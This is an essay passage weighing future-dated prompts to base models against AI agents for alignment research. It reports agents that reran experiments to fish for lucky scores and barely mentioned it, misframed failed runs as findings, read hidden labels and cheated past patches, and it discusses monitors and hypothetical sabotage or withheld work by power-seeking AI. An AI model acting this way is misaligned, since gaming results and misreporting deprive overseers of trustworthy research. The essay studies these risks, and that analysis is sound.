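These are real alignment results, and nobody has reported anything comparable from a future-dated prompt. But they all come from tasks where the goal is to improve a measured score. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, partly because an agent's mistakes are more dangerous where only fallible human judgment could catch them. The agents also mostly refined published ideas rather than producing the missing ones that Yudkowsky's textbook was supposed to contain. On flattery, 98 percent of their proposals used one known technique. Cotton-Barratt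 (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, classes choosing what to measure as conceptual research, which is harder to automate because it gives no verifiable signal of progress. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, expects that people will still have to decide which metrics are worth improving, even if they can leave the improving to AI systems they don't trust.

A test by the research group Epoch AI comes closer to what a future-dated prompt is meant to do. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Sol achieved 15 percent of the paper's improvement, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments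 until a run scored better by chance, and their reports contained little or no mention of this.

Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training but still couldn't fully match its result. Carrying out an idea evidently takes much more skill than just having it. This also counts against future-dated prompts, because even if a model predicted a future paper perfectly, someone would still have to get its method working.

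Models have also shown weaknesses in broader tests of research work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned nothing, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any of the tasks. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

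In mathematics, the direct approach has been far more successful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Working on problems directly also produced the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's solutions to a large batch of open problems, which are the kind of results a user would have hoped to get from a prompt with a heading dated 2050.

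Much of the large contrast between the proofs and Epoch AI's results probably comes from how easily each kind of work can be marked right or wrong. Developers can train a model on thousands of problems with definite answers, but they have no comparable supply of examples of good research judgment.

### Comparing the two methods

Nearly all the evidence on quality favours asking directly, though partly because nobody seems to have tested whether a future date improves a model's research. The closest indirect evidence is how much post-training helped in *Priced Guidance*. A user could also put a future-dated heading in front of a post-trained model, but the heading was mainly meant to stop the model from imitating a mediocre author, and developers now train models to give good answers to anyone who asks.

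Agents can also run experiments, which a model continuing a document can't do. Wen and colleagues found some evidence that this matters. When they had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, the agents that worked from the pool made much slower progress than agents that started from a vague direction and developed their ideas while experimenting. Many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice. An agent can run a quick test and drop such an idea after an hour, but a model predicting a paper commits to the idea on the first page without testing it.

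Asking directly also lets the model reason more. A post-trained model can reason at length before it answers, and an agent can carry what it learns from one attempt into the next. In one run on deception, Claude made more than 150 attempts. A future-dated laboratory notebook would narrow this difference, but the experiments in it would never have taken place.

A predicted paper carries the name of somebody who didn't write it, while an agent's report is openly the work of an AI and comes with a log of what the agent did. The log can be more useful than the report. Fable 5 mentioned its repeated runs only in passing in its final write-up, but Owen and Bye found in the transcript that it had made them "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Human authors fish for good numbers too, so a predictor will sometimes write a paper as an author who did, but there will be no transcript of that author's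 work to check.

Predicting a finished document does have an advantage on agency, because a document does nothing until somebody acts on it, although a hostile predicted author could still make it dangerous to read. An agent needs access to computers and has to choose actions for their results. Anthropic used a model to monitor about 1,600 transcripts from the August study and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4 percent. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that later models may not.

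Ease of checking is the hardest point to judge. An agent can provide code and results that a reviewer can rerun, and Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to think of them. However, these models were trained partly by rewarding output that scored well or that evaluators approved of, which may teach them to make the mistakes that evaluators overlook. Carlsmith gives the example of flattering the evaluator's existing views. A base model wasn't trained this way, so its mistakes should resemble those of human authors, which reviewers have practice finding. Part of this benefit disappears if the user generates a hundred papers and keeps the most convincing one, because the user is then selecting for output that an evaluator approves of, as the training did.

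### What the future-dated prompt still offers

Supporters wanted to date prompts in the future mainly to bring out abilities that a plain request left unused, without creating an agent. Post-training is now the main way to bring out those abilities. The best remaining case for future-dated prompts rests on avoiding an agent, and on the kinds of research for which nobody can write a scoring rule.

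The safety argument has become easier to illustrate since 2023. Training an agent on tasks rewards whatever raises the score, so it is unsurprising that some agents read off hidden labels or fished for lucky runs. When Wen and colleagues tried to patch their setup, the agents found new ways to cheat. The cheating in these studies corrupted some results, but the same tendency could be disastrous in an agent capable of superhuman research, and people would have put that agent in charge of making other systems safe. A predictor's training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its output, and Bengio and colleagues at LawZero want to guarantee this property.

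Carlsmith describes a worse possibility, in which an AI system that secretly seeks power sabotages its alignment research or withholds its best work. Checking can catch some sabotage, but even perfect checking can't reveal a good idea the system never wrote down. If such motives come from task training, a base model given a future-dated heading would be a useful second source, since it would have no reason to hold back. But Carlsmith allows that ordinary pretraining might produce such motives too, in which case the base model would offer no protection.

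The other argument concerns conceptual research. Developers improve agents by scoring their results, but nobody knows how to score a new account of what alignment means. A predictor doesn't need such a score, because it learns from philosophy papers the same way it learns from physics papers, by predicting the next token. Its training therefore covers conceptual work that task training can hardly reach, and the agents' lead should be smallest there. But the predictor learns what researchers will write and accept, which is an especially poor guide to the truth in conceptual fields.

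Both arguments are strongest for a pure base model, so a laboratory that replaced its agents with future-dated prompts would lose a lot of proven ability for a safety benefit nobody has measured.

A laboratory could use both. Wen and colleagues found that their agents made faster progress when each began with a different direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few familiar ones. Titles and abstracts of varied predicted papers might supply such directions, which the agents would then test. The evidence for this is thin. Agents in the August study did no better when they started from human researchers' ideas, and there is no particular reason to expect a predictor's ideas to help more.

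Predicted criticism looks more promising. Once an agent has produced a method that scores well, a user could give a base model a heading dated 2031 for an article on why the field abandoned that method. The model doesn't have to invent a solution. If the article describes a specific way the method could fail, people or agents can test for that failure now, so it doesn't matter much whether researchers in 2031 would really write the article.
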